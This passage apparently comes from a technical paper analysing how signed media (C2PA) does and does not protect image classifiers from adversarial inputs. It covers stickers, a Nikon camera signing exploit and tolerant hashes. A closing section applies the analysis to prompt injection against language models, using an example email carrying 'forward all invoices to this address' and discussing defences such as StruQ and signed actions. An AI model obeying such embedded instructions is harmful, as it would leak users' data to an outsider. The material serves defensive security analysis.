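|---|---|---|
| Scene | Puts a sticker on the sign | passes |
| Camera, before signing | Feeds in a stored image | passes |
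| File, after signing | Changes pixels | fails |
| File, in bytes that the hash skips | Changes the location data | passes |
| File as a whole | Substitutes an older signed photograph | passes |
| Manifest | Deletes it | finds no signature |
| Classifier's computer, after the check | Changes pixels on their way to the classifier | has already passed |

The sticker is part of what the camera sees, so the camera signs an honest photograph of an altered sign. With a sticker, the attacker changes the task's distribution instead of an input drawn from it. If $\alpha_A$ is the classifier's error rate on photographs of scenes that the attacker has arranged, the proof of Theorem 8 gives only

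$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \alpha_A + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

Suppose a classifier misreads 1.5% of ordinary road signs and 80% of those with a particular sticker (invented figures). Signing the photographs leaves the 80% unchanged, because the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. A sticker does give the attacker less control than editing pixels, since it has to work from different angles and in different light.

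An attacker can easily delete the manifest, and C2PA does not protect against this. If a classifier labels unsigned pictures as usual, the attacker can remove the signature and change the pixels freely. The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to reject everything unsigned. A car with a known camera can do this if it can respond safely to a rejection, but a website that accepts pictures from the public would reject most of them.

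An older photograph of a different sign also has a valid signature. C2PA's timestamps don't reliably prevent this substitution. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A car's computer could instead send its camera a new random number for each frame, and the camera could sign the number together with the image. (This remedy is not in their paper.)

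Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had stored the location in bytes that the hash skips, so the validator they tested displayed the false location without a warning. The change would affect a classifier that uses the location as well as the pixels, but not one that reads only pixels.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

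Nikon (2025) added signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it within about a week. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He took a picture with the other, moved the memory card to the signing camera, and selected the picture as the first half of a multiple exposure. He left the lens cap on for the second half. The signing camera combined the picture with a black frame and signed the result, which passed an online verification tool.

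Horshack then did the same without photographing anything. He converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw file format, and the camera signed that too, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). An attacker could presumably get an adversarial image signed this way, although the adversarial changes would have to survive the camera's conversion to JPEG.

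Horshack's camera signed the pug picture, so the picture isn't a forgery and the signature scheme remained secure. The proof of Theorem 8 fails because it assumes that the attacker cannot get the same signer to sign $x'$. The camera's multiple-exposure function made this possible with almost no computation.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Cameras that already held a certificate could still sign, as long as their owners kept them disconnected from Nikon's online service. Later that month, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, which would also make their genuine photographs useless as proof of origin. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November.

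Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocations. PetaPixel reported that the available tools didn't check for them by default, and that Horshack's images failed validation once he forced the check. Golaszewski and colleagues explain that C2PA made the check optional to protect users' privacy. When they tested the AI-generated picture, Adobe's validator accepted the signature and another conforming validator rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. They add that the April 2026 version of the specification addressed none of their concerns. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

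Theorem 8 also assumes that every honest signature passes verification. Golaszewski and colleagues report a counterexample from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, in which a signed image passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Each rejection of an unchanged input raises $\alpha$.

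### Compression and resizing

Compressing or resizing a photograph changes its hash and so invalidates its signature, just as tampering does. This is a problem for pictures that pass through websites and editing programs, but it need not be one inside a car, where the camera can sign exactly the data that the classifier reads.

C2PA handles edits mainly by signing them. A program that resizes a photograph creates a new manifest, which records the change and refers to the old one. The classifier must then trust the editing program's key as well as the camera's. If the program signs whatever its user produces, an attacker can use it to get a signature on $x'$, as Horshack did with the camera.

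A stricter program could verify the original photograph and sign only the results of a fixed set $T$ of edits. The proof of Theorem 8 then gives a bound that is not in the specification:

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \Pr[h(t(x)) \ne y \text{ for some } t \in T] + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

The set $T$ includes leaving the image unchanged, and $F$ may now forge under either the program's key or the camera's. If the program may crop up to 20 pixels from each side, the attacker can choose among $21^4 = 194{,}481$ versions of a photograph. An evaluator can measure the first term directly by running the classifier on all of them, which would be impossible if the program could change pixels arbitrarily.

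The alternative is to sign a tolerant hash, or fingerprint, which stays the same when an image changes slightly. C2PA uses fingerprints and invisible watermarks to reconnect an image with its lost manifest, but forbids using them in place of the cryptographic hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites evidence that attackers can craft content whose fingerprint or watermark matches someone else's manifest.

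With a tolerant hash $H$, the attacker can reuse the signature on $x$ if it finds a misclassified image $x'$ with $H(x') = H(x)$. If the hash ignores every change of up to $t$ pixels, the adversarial risk is at least the unsigned classifier's risk under those changes. The same is true of a signature scheme that tolerates small changes to the message.

Classifying the thumbnail instead could avoid this problem, though C2PA doesn't propose it. The camera's signature covers the thumbnail separately from the main picture. If a website compresses the main picture but keeps the manifest, the thumbnail is still intact, and a classifier could verify and label it. Changes to the main picture then can't affect the label, but a person who looks at the altered picture may see something different from what the classifier labelled.

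### Signed text for language models

Language models face a related problem called prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as an email or a web page, makes a model ignore its instructions. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes marking boundaries within a prompt cryptographically, and points out that earlier defences don't use cryptography to verify the parts of a prompt.

Signed-Prompt doesn't use digital signatures. As *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes it, a language model replaces permitted commands with character strings that rarely occur in ordinary text, and a model later checks for those strings. The method has no counterpart to unforgeability, since anyone who learns the string for a command can put it in any message. The same survey reports that StruQ, a defence that separates instructions from user data by their format, reduced the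 success rate of the manual attacks tested on Llama and Mistral models to below 2%.

Ordinary software outside the model can verify a real signature, but this protects less than it does for images, because the signature may cover only part of the input. Suppose a user signs the instruction "summarise this email", and the email contains "forward all invoices to this address". The software confirms that the user wrote the instruction and finds no signature on the email. It can't reject the email, because the model needs the text to write the summary. The model then reads both, and the proof of Theorem 8 places no limit on how the unsigned part affects the output.

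Software can restore part of the guarantee by checking actions instead of text. It could block any message unless the user has signed its recipient and attachments. An attacker who wants the invoices would then have to forge a signature, whatever the model outputs. This check would not protect the wording of the summary.

Authors can also sign the documents themselves. C2PA's specification covers plain text, with the manifest stored as invisible characters that the hash skips. The signature reveals later changes to the document, but an author can sign a document that contains malicious instructions. The software should delete the invisible characters before the model reads the text, because an attacker could hide instructions in them without invalidating the hash.

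### Which assumptions hold

Certificates prevent key swapping in all the photographic cases, as long as the authorities certify only devices and programs that sign what they should. None of these cases allows public sampling, because only certified devices and programs can produce accepted examples. The cases differ in two other assumptions of Theorem 8:

| Case | The attacker has no influence on what the signer signs | The signature fixes everything the classifier reads |
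|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed after signing | yes | yes |
| Sticker on a traffic sign | no | yes |
| Nikon's multiple exposures | no | yes |
| Signed resizing or cropping | only up to the choice of a permitted edit | yes |
| Tolerant hash | yes | no |
| Signed thumbnail | yes | yes, if the classifier ignores the main picture |
| Signed instruction with an outsider's email | yes | no |
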